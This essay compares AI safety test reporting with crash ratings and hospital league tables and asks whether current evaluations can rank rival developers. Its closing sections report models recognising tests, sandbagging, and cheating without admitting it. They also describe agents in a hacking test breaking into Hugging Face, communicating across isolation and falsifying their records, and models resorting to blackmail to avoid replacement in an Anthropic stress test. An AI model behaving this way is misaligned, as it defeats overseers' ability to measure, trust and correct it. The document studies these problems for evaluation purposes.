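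The accident record is probably what AI lacks most. NHTSA has kept records of every fatal head-on collision in the United States since 1975, and Kahane still had to wait until 1993 for enough crashes in which the drivers wore belts. Nobody keeps a comparable record for AI, and California's planned incident summaries won't name companies. Even a full record would have the Corvette problem, because a model that criminals prefer would look bad however strong its safeguards were. For everyday failures, a large company could create an equivalent of the head-on collision by giving two models the same work and counting how often each one exceeds its instructions.

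Cars stay much the same for years, so a rating remains valid while the evidence builds up. AI models change faster. AISI was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and GPT-6 Astra by September, and a developer can change a model's filters overnight. Cars are starting to have this problem too, and Euro NCAP now publishes the software version of each car it tests. An AI authority would at least have to publish the version of each model it tests, and retest often. But an AI developer can also fix a weakness without waiting for a new design, whereas Toyota waited for one to fix the passenger's side.

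Buying the product is the easiest condition for AI testers to meet, at least for models on public sale. Even car testers don't always do it, since IIHS accepts manufacturers' own data for some ratings. A car bought from a dealer stays the same after the sale, but most leading AI models run on the developer's computers, where the developer could in principle recognise a tester's account and give it more cautious answers. Testers fully control only open-weight models, and they still need the developer's help to test the capabilities of closed ones.

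## What hospital league tables did to care

Crash tests run every car into the same barrier at the same speed, but hospitals treat different patients and can partly choose whom they treat. A hospital with bad results therefore has more ways than a carmaker to improve its score without improving its care. Governments and employers have published results for named hospitals for decades, and researchers have compared the outcomes with those in places that published nothing. In Wisconsin, researchers also compared public reports with confidential ones, which is close to the choice an AI testing authority faces.

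### New York's heart surgeons

In December 1990 New York's health department began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The first figures covered operations in 1989. The department named individual surgeons only after the newspaper Newsday sued for their results and won. The department began publishing surgeons' results in 1992, and Pennsylvania began naming both hospitals and surgeons that November, according to *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003).

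A raw death rate would count unfairly against hospitals that take the sickest patients. New York therefore uses risk adjustment, which corrects for how ill patients were before surgery. A statistical model uses details such as age and other diseases to estimate each patient's chance of dying. Adding up the estimates for a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths. The state divides actual deaths by expected deaths and multiplies the result by the statewide death rate. The state's more recent figures count deaths from any cause within 30 days or during the hospital stay, whichever is longer, according to *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes*, which uses them.

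Suppose 3% of bypass patients die across the state, and two hospitals each operate on 500 people.

| | Northside | Southside |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients (1% expected to die) | 125 | 375 |
| High-risk patients (5% expected to die) | 375 | 125 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 10 |
| Actual deaths | 16 | 14 |
| Raw death rate | 3.2% | 2.8% |
| Actual ÷ expected deaths | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.4% | 4.2% |

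Southside has the lower raw rate, but only because most of its patients were fairly healthy. After adjustment it looks much worse than Northside.

Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that risk-adjusted deaths in New York had dropped sharply since publication began. Four years later, Peterson and colleagues compared elderly patients there with those in other states and estimated that the reports had cut deaths within 30 days of surgery by 0.7 percentage points. Hospitals responded to bad results. Mark Chassin, a former state health commissioner, wrote that a hospital publicly identified as the worst in the state became more likely to get the resources it needed to fix the problem (quoted in Bevan and Fasolo, 2013, *Models of governance of public services*).

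Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued in 1995 that hospitals had also started to record more risk factors. If Southside's doctors record enough extra conditions to move 125 patients from low risk to high risk, its expected deaths rise from 10 to 15. With the same 14 deaths, its adjusted rate falls from 4.2% to 2.8%, which is better than the state average. This need not be cheating, since doctors may have recorded conditions carelessly before anyone used them to calculate a score. But if every hospital does it and the model stays the same, the whole state appears to improve.

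Critics also suspected surgeons of turning away the patients most likely to die. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year might expect two deaths, and a third would raise the death rate by half. Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the penalty for accepting sick patients, but surgeons can see risks that the data leave out. Two patients may both be recorded as having diabetes when one is far sicker. In a 1996 survey by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

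Dranove and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies had looked only at people who had the operation, so those studies could not have detected harm to people whom surgeons turned away. Their own study followed nearly all elderly Americans who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 1.77 million people. Hospitals had little chance to select these patients because a heart attack is an emergency.

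The results depended heavily on which patients were counted. The share of bypass patients who died within a year fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania relative to other states, much as earlier studies had found. But the death rate among all heart attack patients did not fall and may have risen slightly.

Surgeons had shifted towards healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues measured illness by how much each patient's hospital care had cost in the previous year. By that measure, bypass patients in the two states became about 4–5% healthier relative to those elsewhere, but heart attack patients did not. Heart attack patients who had not been in hospital during the previous year became more likely to get a bypass. Those who had been in hospital did not, and they also got fewer angioplasties, which open the artery with a small balloon. In this sicker group, the share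 who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.4%. Repeat heart attacks also rose. The study found a significant rise in deaths in this group under one assumption about when the reports took effect, but not under another.

Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run. The evidence that surgeons avoided the sickest patients is strong, but the amount of harm is harder to explain. Among the sicker patients, bypasses hardly changed and angioplasties fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points. That fall is smaller than the rise in heart failure, so it cannot explain the whole rise, even if every missing angioplasty had put someone back in hospital. The researchers suggest that delays in treatment and other changes their data did not capture also contributed.

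They also cautioned that their data covered at most the first four years, and that over a longer period bad surgeons might stop operating and others might improve. One benefit was already visible, because the sickest heart attack patients increasingly went to teaching hospitals, which are probably better at treating them.

The researchers proposed publishing results for everyone with an illness, not just those who have a particular operation. A hospital can't avoid a heart attack patient who arrives by ambulance as easily as a surgeon can decline to operate. California and Wisconsin already reported deaths by illness, and the researchers found no robust sign that hospitals there were avoiding sick patients.

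An AI authority that gives every model the same test does not need to adjust the results for risk. It would need to do so only if it compared counts of real incidents, which depend partly on who uses each model. The closest equivalent to a hospital choosing its patients would be a developer choosing which models to submit, and the authority could prevent that by selecting the models itself.

### Public reports against private ones

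Supporters of confidentiality can agree that feedback improves safety but argue that developers will act on it even if the results stay private. *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2003) tested this argument among Wisconsin hospitals.

In autumn 2001 the Alliance, a group of employers that buys health care together, published a report on the safety of 24 hospitals in southern Wisconsin. After adjusting for patients' risk, it rated each hospital's record on deaths and complications as better than expected, as expected or worse than expected. The ratings covered surgery, non-surgical care, hip and knee operations, heart care and maternity care. The report listed the best hospitals at the top and marked them with a band of colour. The Alliance inserted it in the Madison newspaper, and employers posted it to their workers'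 homes.

Hibbard and colleagues randomly assigned Wisconsin's other general hospitals to receive either a confidential report on their own performance or no report. Nine months later the researchers asked all three groups what they were doing to improve, concentrating on maternity and heart care, where the ratings had varied most. A follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), measured results after two years.

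| | Public report | Private report | No report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of improvement efforts in maternity care, out of 7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Average number of improvement efforts in heart care, out of 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Hospitals with poor maternity ratings that were working to reduce bleeding after birth | 88% | 27% | 9% |
| Hospitals with poor maternity ratings that still had them two years later | 1 of 8 | about two thirds of 15 | nearly two thirds of 12 |

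The figures on bleeding after birth are especially informative because the hospitals thought this bleeding was a major cause of their low maternity ratings. Hospitals with private reports had the same information about their performance as those in the public report, but were far less likely to act on it. The two-year results suggest that the extra effort worked. Poor ratings tend to improve by chance, but that should have helped the worst hospitals in all three groups.

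The result was less clear when Hibbard and colleagues compared average changes in maternity scores and took account of hospital size. Public and private reports then did about equally well, and both did better than no report. Public reports lost their advantage mainly because the rating of one large regional hospital in the public report got worse. Without that hospital, they again did better than private reports. But leaving out the hospital that weakens a result is hard to justify, particularly as a large hospital probably delivers more babies than several small ones. The study is therefore good evidence that publication makes more hospitals act, but weaker evidence that it makes patients safer than confidential feedback does.

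The researchers also could not randomly choose which hospitals to put in the public report. The 24 hospitals in the report were similar to the rest in size and earlier performance, but the Alliance had already been pressing them to improve. The hospitals reported their own improvement efforts, although statewide work to prevent bleeding after birth later supported their answers.

Hospitals with poor ratings expected damage to their public image but not to their market share, and they were right. Hibbard and colleagues found no movement of patients away from badly rated hospitals or towards well-rated ones in the year after publication. Two years after publication, only 10% of people who had come across the report said they had used it to choose or recommend a hospital, but almost half had talked to someone about it. Doctors in that part of Wisconsin usually worked with a single hospital,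 so changing hospitals would often have meant changing doctors too.

Publication in Wisconsin seems to have worked through Berwick's change route to improvement rather than his selection route. This supports the idea that an AI developer might respond to a bad public result even if it lost no customers. It also suggests that a developer may do less about a weakness when AISI reports it privately than it would if the public knew.

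The report also made hospitals resentful. Those in it thought it less accurate than hospitals in the other two groups did, and those with the lowest maternity ratings had the lowest opinion of it. The hospitals could not withdraw, because the ratings came from records that the state already collected. AI developers can withdraw from voluntary testing, so the experiment can't show how publication would affect their cooperation.

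### England's stars

England tried a much harsher version from 2001 to 2005, when it rated all National Health Service (NHS) trusts, which run hospitals and ambulances, from zero to three stars each year. The stars depended mainly on a few "key targets", most of which were about waiting times for hospitals, and less on about 40 other indicators. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) reports that 12 trusts got no stars in the first year and that six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Trusts with three stars got public praise and more freedom from central control.

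Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had very similar health services and also increased spending, but they did not give hospitals star ratings. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, according to *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006).

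These official figures are not quite comparable. Scotland left out patients who had put off treatment or whom doctors considered a low priority, and in December 2002 these patients made up 28% of everyone waiting. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) dealt with this by using three sets of data. In all three, long waits in England fell relative to Scotland. The share of patients waiting more than six months fell by about a fifth, and the share waiting more than a year by about 60%. Besley and colleagues found similar effects when they compared England with Wales. At a typical English trust, a nine-month target cut the number of people waiting between nine and 12 months by 67%.

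However, this policy combined publication with tougher targets for English managers, who could also lose their jobs. Propper and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures.

Evidence from schools comes closer to isolating the effect of publication. In 2001 Wales stopped publishing league tables of secondary schools' exam results, while England continued. Ministers could not sack head teachers in either country. The University of Bristol's *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, a summary by Gwyn Bevan and Deborah Wilson, reports that Welsh pupils then fell behind English ones by nearly two grades a year in their exams at 16. The schools with the poorest and lowest-ability pupils fell behind most, and gaming by English schools did not explain the difference. Bevan and Wilson concluded that rankings worked mainly by damaging reputations, and that better comparative information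 is not enough by itself because the people in charge need an outside incentive to respond.

### How the NHS met its targets

A target set in 1996 required ambulance trusts to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but some were still managing only about 40% just before star ratings began. Once their ratings depended on the target, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. Bevan and Hood describe an inquiry that found that a third of trusts had "corrected" some response times to less than eight minutes. The number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. Trusts also differed in what they counted as life-threatening, with some putting fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

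Hospitals had a target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Some made patients wait outside in ambulances until staff were confident of seeing them in time, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. Another target required hospitals to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, so some put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had been.

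Nobody audited the figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood could not determine how much of the improvement was genuine. Some of it almost certainly was, because hospital discharge records, one of Propper's three sources, also showed a fall in long waits. The government did not use these records to check whether managers had met their targets, so managers had less reason to falsify them.

Even discharge records miss some delays, because they count the wait from the day a doctor decides to admit the patient. A hospital can shorten the recorded wait by making that decision later. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England?* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues suggesting that something like this happened between 2006 and 2009, after the star ratings had ended. Official waits fell drastically, but patients' total waiting time did not. Patients with shorter official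 waits had spent longer having tests and assessments before they joined the list.

Hospitals also met targets honestly but to the detriment of other patients. Bevan and Wilson found that each year hospitals concentrated on patients whose waits risked breaching that year's target or the next year's, while waits grew for patients who had joined the list much more recently. Besley and colleagues found some evidence that this initially increased the average wait.

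### Work that nobody counts

The eye department at one large English hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Bevan and Hood report that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and that this was probably an undercount.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had explained in 1991 why rewarding one task can damage another. Suppose an eye clinic has 40 appointments a day to divide between new patients and follow-ups. It sees the most urgent cases in each group first, so the first ten appointments in each group are worth 10 points each to patients, the next ten are worth 6 each, the next ten 3 each and the last ten 1 each.

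| New patients seen | Follow-ups seen | Value to new patients | Value to follow-up patients | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| 30 | 10 | 190 | 100 | 290 |
| 40 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Patients do best when a clinic splits its work evenly between new patients and follow-ups. But if the government counts only new patients, the clinic can double its score by abandoning follow-ups, even though the total value of its work falls by more than a third.

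In a simple version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, a worker spends t₁ hours on one task and t₂ hours on another. She earns a reward of α for each hour on the first task and β for each hour on the second, and her effort has a cost C that depends only on her total hours. She chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

αt₁ + βt₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

An hour takes her the same effort whichever task she spends it on, so she spends all her time on the better-rewarded one. If nobody can measure the second task, β is zero, and even a small reward for the first task leads her to spend no time on the second (t₂ = 0). If neither task is rewarded, she has no reason to prefer one and may as well divide her time as her employer asks. Holmström and Milgrom therefore argued that a flat salary can be better than a bonus when an important part of the job is hard to measure.

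Measuring more tasks helps if the measures are good. The Commonwealth Fund describes a later Wisconsin scheme that published many measures for groups of doctors. Care improved in many areas, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, but the doctors said they had to choose which measures to act on because they couldn't act on them all. In England, even about 40 extra indicators did not make the stars a reliable guide to a hospital's care. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care.

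AI developers also have limited staff and computing power. If a regulator scored a developer only on how rarely its model helped with dangerous chemistry, the developer could raise its score by making the model refuse chemistry homework. The regulator could prevent this by also counting refusals of harmless requests. But it cannot score risks that nobody yet knows how to test, and a developer might neglect those to improve its published scores.

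### How much a rank means

A league table can mislead even if nobody games it. The statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter warned in 1996 that most schools or hospitals in a table differ too little, given the role of chance, to justify ranking them.

If 20 equally good hospitals each do 200 bypass operations a year with a 2.5% risk of death, they will average five deaths each. In a typical year, though, the luckiest will have about one death and the unluckiest about nine. A newspaper could truthfully report that patients at the bottom hospital died nine times as often as patients at the top one, and the two might change places the next year.

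Real differences between hospitals are easy to miss for the same reason. Patients would want to know if one hospital's true death rate was 2% and another's was 3%. With 200 operations a year each, the hospitals would average four and six deaths, but in about one year in five the worse one would have fewer deaths than the better one. Combining several years of data helps, but the surgeons may have changed by then. An AI tester, by contrast, can run more attempts on the same model.

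Goldstein and Spiegelhalter recommended showing the uncertainty around each result and using league tables mainly to decide which institutions to examine more closely. New York took a similar approach, which Bevan and Fasolo describe as identifying hospitals whose death rates were significantly above or below average, without ranking them.

That is statistically sounder than a ranking, but it may put less pressure on hospitals. Hibbard and colleagues thought their report worked partly because readers could quickly see which hospitals were best and worst. Their three broad ratings seem a reasonable compromise, since a hospital had to do noticeably better or worse than expected to stand out. But the Alliance then listed the hospitals in order of performance, which encouraged readers to compare hospitals next to each other on the list, even though their performance might not have differed.

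### What the reviews found

Reviews of the research mostly agree that patients seldom switch hospitals because of published results. A 2008 review by Fung and colleagues found that effects varied. Bevan and Fasolo report that Fung and colleagues attributed improvement partly to patients' choices, and that Hibbard thought concern for reputation was a better explanation. Besley and colleagues cite the same review and an earlier one as evidence that patients did not use the information to leave poor hospitals for good ones. The evidence is disputed even for New York. Bevan and Fasolo write that patients there kept going to hospitals with significantly high death rates, but a 1998 study by Mukamel and Mushlin found that highly rated hospitals and surgeons gained market share.

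Hospitals are more likely than patients to respond to published ratings, but they don't always do so. According to Besley and colleagues, reviews often find that publication alone had little impact. Hibbard argues that this is because most reports are too complicated to affect anyone's reputation. To affect reputations, she says, a report needs to rank hospitals, reach the public, be easy to understand and be followed by another report, so that everyone can see who has improved. Wisconsin's report met most of these conditions, although the Alliance never published the promised second edition. England's star ratings met all of them.

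The evidence is weakest on whether patients end up healthier. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, covers a scheme in Cleveland that published hospitals' results during the 1990s. Deaths fell there, but no faster than in the rest of Ohio, and hospitals the scheme had singled out for unusual results changed no differently from the others. In 2018 Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed only the more rigorous studies and judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy directly.

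## Whether today's AI safety tests can rank rival developers

Chance should distort AI test results less than hospital rankings, because testers can repeat a test as often as their budget allows. In 2026, though, AISI published some very close results from rather few runs.

### Three successes out of 105

AISI measures hacking skill partly with "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of characters. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The gap was within the margin of error, but Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 had "outperformed" Mythos on these tasks.

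AISI runs each task at this level five times, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The four scores that The Decoder reported all fit 21 tasks with five runs each, or 105 attempts per model. GPT-5.5 would then have succeeded 75 times and Mythos 72 times. The last column shows each score's 95% confidence interval, assuming the attempts were independent. This is roughly the range of true success rates that could easily have produced the score.

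| Model | Developer | Expert tasks solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | 63–80% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | 60–77% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | 43–62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | 39–58% |

Two equally skilled models would differ by three or more successes in about 70% of such comparisons. The test does seem to separate the top two models from the bottom two, but each pair contains one model from each company. The results are therefore some evidence of which models are better at hacking, but almost no evidence of which developer is ahead. Mythos had also scored 73% in AISI's first report on it, so its score changed by more than the gap between the two companies.

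If the true gap is 2.9 percentage points, AISI would need about 4,000 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting it, or about 190 runs of each task instead of five. AISI allows up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and it paid roughly $85 per 100 million tokens to run two of Anthropic's Opus models. At that price, 4,000 attempts would cost at most about $170,000, which is not prohibitive.

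More runs would settle which model is better at those 21 tasks, but a reader probably wants to know which is better at hacking in general, and the tasks are only a small sample of that. If GPT-5.5 always solved some tasks and always failed the others, five runs would reveal no more than one, and the margin of error on its score would be about ±19 points rather than ±9. AISI's *Optimal stopping* deals with both kinds of uncertainty. It introduces software that keeps testing where results are unclear and stops where they are precise enough. In trials on public tests, this eliminated 57% to 97% of the planned runs. An authority could use those runs for new tasks and for pairs of models that are too close to call. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues similarly argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* for replacing tests of fixed size, because ranking models can take more data than other uses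 of a test.

AISI's simulated attacks leave even more room for chance. Mythos completed a 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Those results are compatible with true success rates of 7% to 65% for Mythos and 3% to 56% for GPT-5.5. If the true rates were 30% and 20%, AISI would need about 290 runs per model for an 80% chance of telling them apart, which would cost about $25,000 per model at Opus prices. Counting completed steps gives more information per run, and by that measure the two models were about level, at around 22 steps.

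A few runs are enough to rank two models when the difference between them is enormous. In December 2026, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported on a harder simulation, Zero Energy, whose network has no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The gap between the two newer models and GPT-5.6 Sol is clear without a confidence interval, but all three are OpenAI's, so these results don't compare rival developers.

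### The same test under different conditions

Even a precise score depends on how the testers ran the test. One of the most important conditions is the computing budget, usually a limit on how many tokens the model may use. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), an AISI study, tested up to 12 models on seven tests with much larger budgets than usual. Raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, but a far larger increase added 0.3 points on a set of medical conversations.

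No standard correction can therefore convert a score obtained under a low token limit into one obtained under a high limit. Newer models also tend to gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a low limit can hide real differences between models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, based on how long a human expert would need. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's time horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours, and that of the best models from about two hours to 14 hours.

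Scores also depend on whether models get feedback. When McFadyen and colleagues let models retry questions on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose by about 9 points without feedback and 25 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. That difference of about 16 points is more than five times the gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos on AISI's expert tasks. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a range of matched budgets and publishing the whole curve. The low end shows what an attacker with little money could do, and the high end what a well-funded one could.

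It can also be fair to give each model the same amount of money instead of the same number of tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token simulation at about $85 for Opus 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, so a model that comes last when tokens are equal might do much better when spending is equal.

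Models can also change between tests. AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April 2026 and received a newer version within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the 32-step attack in six of ten runs, up from three. Chance alone could explain that rise, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before. GPT-5.5 went from two successes to three, which may also be chance. A table labelled only "Mythos Preview" would not have shown the change of version.

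The tools that testers supply can favour one developer too. Testers usually give every model the same simple "scaffold", the software that lets it run commands and remember what it has done, but this may suit some models better than others. AISI did not tune its scaffold for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It also sometimes gives models internet access, because a capable attacker would have it. When AISI and its foreign counterparts jointly tested AI agents in 2025, they concentrated on method rather than scores, because earlier exercises had shown that small changes could make a large difference to the results.

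Testers also have to decide what to do when a model cheats. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes 50% of the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

| How METR treats runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
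|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Mythos Preview had earlier reached at least 16 hours, so GPT-5.6 Sol would rank below it under the first rule and above it under the other two. METR's tasks also can't measure such long horizons well because, as The Decoder noted, only five of the 228 take a person 16 hours or more. AISI had the same problem, with only six hacking tasks that take an expert eight hours or longer. Mythos and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them, even with a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens.

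### Eight months behind

All of these choices affected the most contested government comparison so far, CAISI's May 2026 report that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the best American models by about eight months. DeepSeek itself reported that the model was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI compared models in much the way that an exam board compares students who have answered questions of different difficulty. Each model has an ability, θ, and each question has a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model answers correctly is

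p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, on a scale where 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, each give or take about 28. On a question that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of answering correctly, Opus would have about a 75% chance. DeepSeek's score was similar to that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

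CAISI tested DeepSeek on nine benchmarks. These are the scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 32 | 46 |
| PortBench (not public) | Software | 44 | 60 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74 | 79 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74 | 72 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90 | 91 |
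| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97 | 92 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96 | 94 |

DeepSeek about matched Opus or beat it in science and mathematics, but fell far behind on the hacking test, PortBench and the puzzle test. CAISI gave the five subjects equal weight, and hacking and puzzles had only one test each. Across the nine benchmarks, these three tests would therefore carry half of the total weight.

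Outsiders can't check two of those three tests, because the questions aren't public. Without those two tests, the gap between the two models' plain average scores shrinks from 4.8 percentage points to 1.4. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from only some of the tasks. A sceptic could fairly say that the eight-month figure depends on two secret tests and one incomplete one, all chosen by a government that wants American companies to be ahead.

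CAISI's cost comparison made DeepSeek look like less of a bargain by excluding expensive American models. It left out those that performed significantly worse than DeepSeek or charged significantly more per token, so only GPT-5.4 mini remained. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks compared, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. AISI compared DeepSeek with Opus 4.5, which had similar skill at short hacking tasks, and found that tasks both models could reliably solve cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek. But CAISI's comparison is reasonable if the question is whether a buyer could find an American model of similar quality and price.

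CAISI has good answers to some of the other criticism. It committed to the benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. It used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

Testers also have good reason to use secret questions, because a model may have seen public ones during training, in which case its score partly reflects memory. DeepSeek did better on public tests than on secret ones, which could mean that it had seen the public questions or that the secret tests demanded skills it lacked. The hacking result slightly favours the second explanation, because DeepSeek did badly on those puzzles even though they came from a public website. Near-perfect mathematics scores are also weak evidence that two models are equally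 able, since the tests may have too few hard questions to separate them.

AISI's later tests provide a partial check, though only for hacking. On short tasks, DeepSeek performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. In the 32-step simulation, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and wasn't the best model at hacking at the time. Two governments, using different tests, therefore found that DeepSeek was behind, but they disagree on by how many months. There probably isn't a single number, because DeepSeek did nearly as well on exam questions but was much further behind on long practical tasks. A company that wanted a model for answering science questions would learn more from the nine scores than from the headline.

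### When a model recognises the test

More runs and matched budgets don't help if a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source AI agent inside a sealed-off part of its own research system. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of AISI's research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

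The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Some also falsified the record of what they had done. METR found falsification, all of it on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

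Suppose two models would each break their instructions in 10% of real jobs. One recognises half of its tests, much as Volkswagen's cars recognised emissions tests, and behaves perfectly in those, so its measured rate is 5%. The other recognises none, so its measured rate is 10%. A published table would make the first model look twice as safe, and running the test 10,000 times would make the measured rates more precise without correcting the error.

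A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look less dangerous than an equally skilled model that tried its best. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise with models that might be hiding their abilities. An authority that published capability scores would need to say which of these checks it had run, because a model with a low score could be hiding its skills rather than lacking them.

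Cheating is easier to find, but AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that models did not reliably admit to it when asked and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not discuss it either. AISI relies on an automated monitor and reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability scores. As far as AISI knows, cheating has not inflated any published score, but it expects these checks to become less effective as models improve. CAISI has also built a tool to search its own transcripts for cheating.

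Results also depend on the situations testers invent. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within the limits of its authority, but in AISI's supply-chain simulations, Astra did worse than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true, because a model may be more careful in most situations and less careful in a few. Two authorities that chose different situations could therefore publish opposite rankings of the same two models.

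Researchers also disagree about what an extreme situation can show. In one Anthropic study, models resorted to blackmail after the researchers closed off other ways to avoid replacement. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes one of the researchers, Lynch, who pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger emphasized that the study was a stress test and did not represent normal use. Although this makes it useful for finding out what a model might do, it is much less useful for telling a customer how often one company's model would do it compared with another's.

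### What each kind of test can support

Tests of hacking and software skills are already good enough to compare developers by name. A computer can check the answers, testers can repeat the runs, and the leading models differ by more than chance on some tasks. An authority would have to publish the version, budget and margin of error with each score, and list models as tied when it can't separate them. It should also not overstate what the scores show. AISI's 32-step simulation has no active defenders, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company. Even labels such as "hard" can mislead. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of its easy challenges and 17% of its hard ones.

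Tests of knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon can show which model answers more questions correctly, but not how much more dangerous that model is.

The evidence on safeguards supports only broad grades. Results depend heavily on who attacks the model and for how long, and another team might need one hour where AISI needed six. But a model that can be broken in ten minutes with a publicly known trick is clearly less well protected than one that withstands seven hours of expert attack. Grades as broad as "minutes", "hours" and "days" could show that difference without ranking a six-hour result above a five-hour one.

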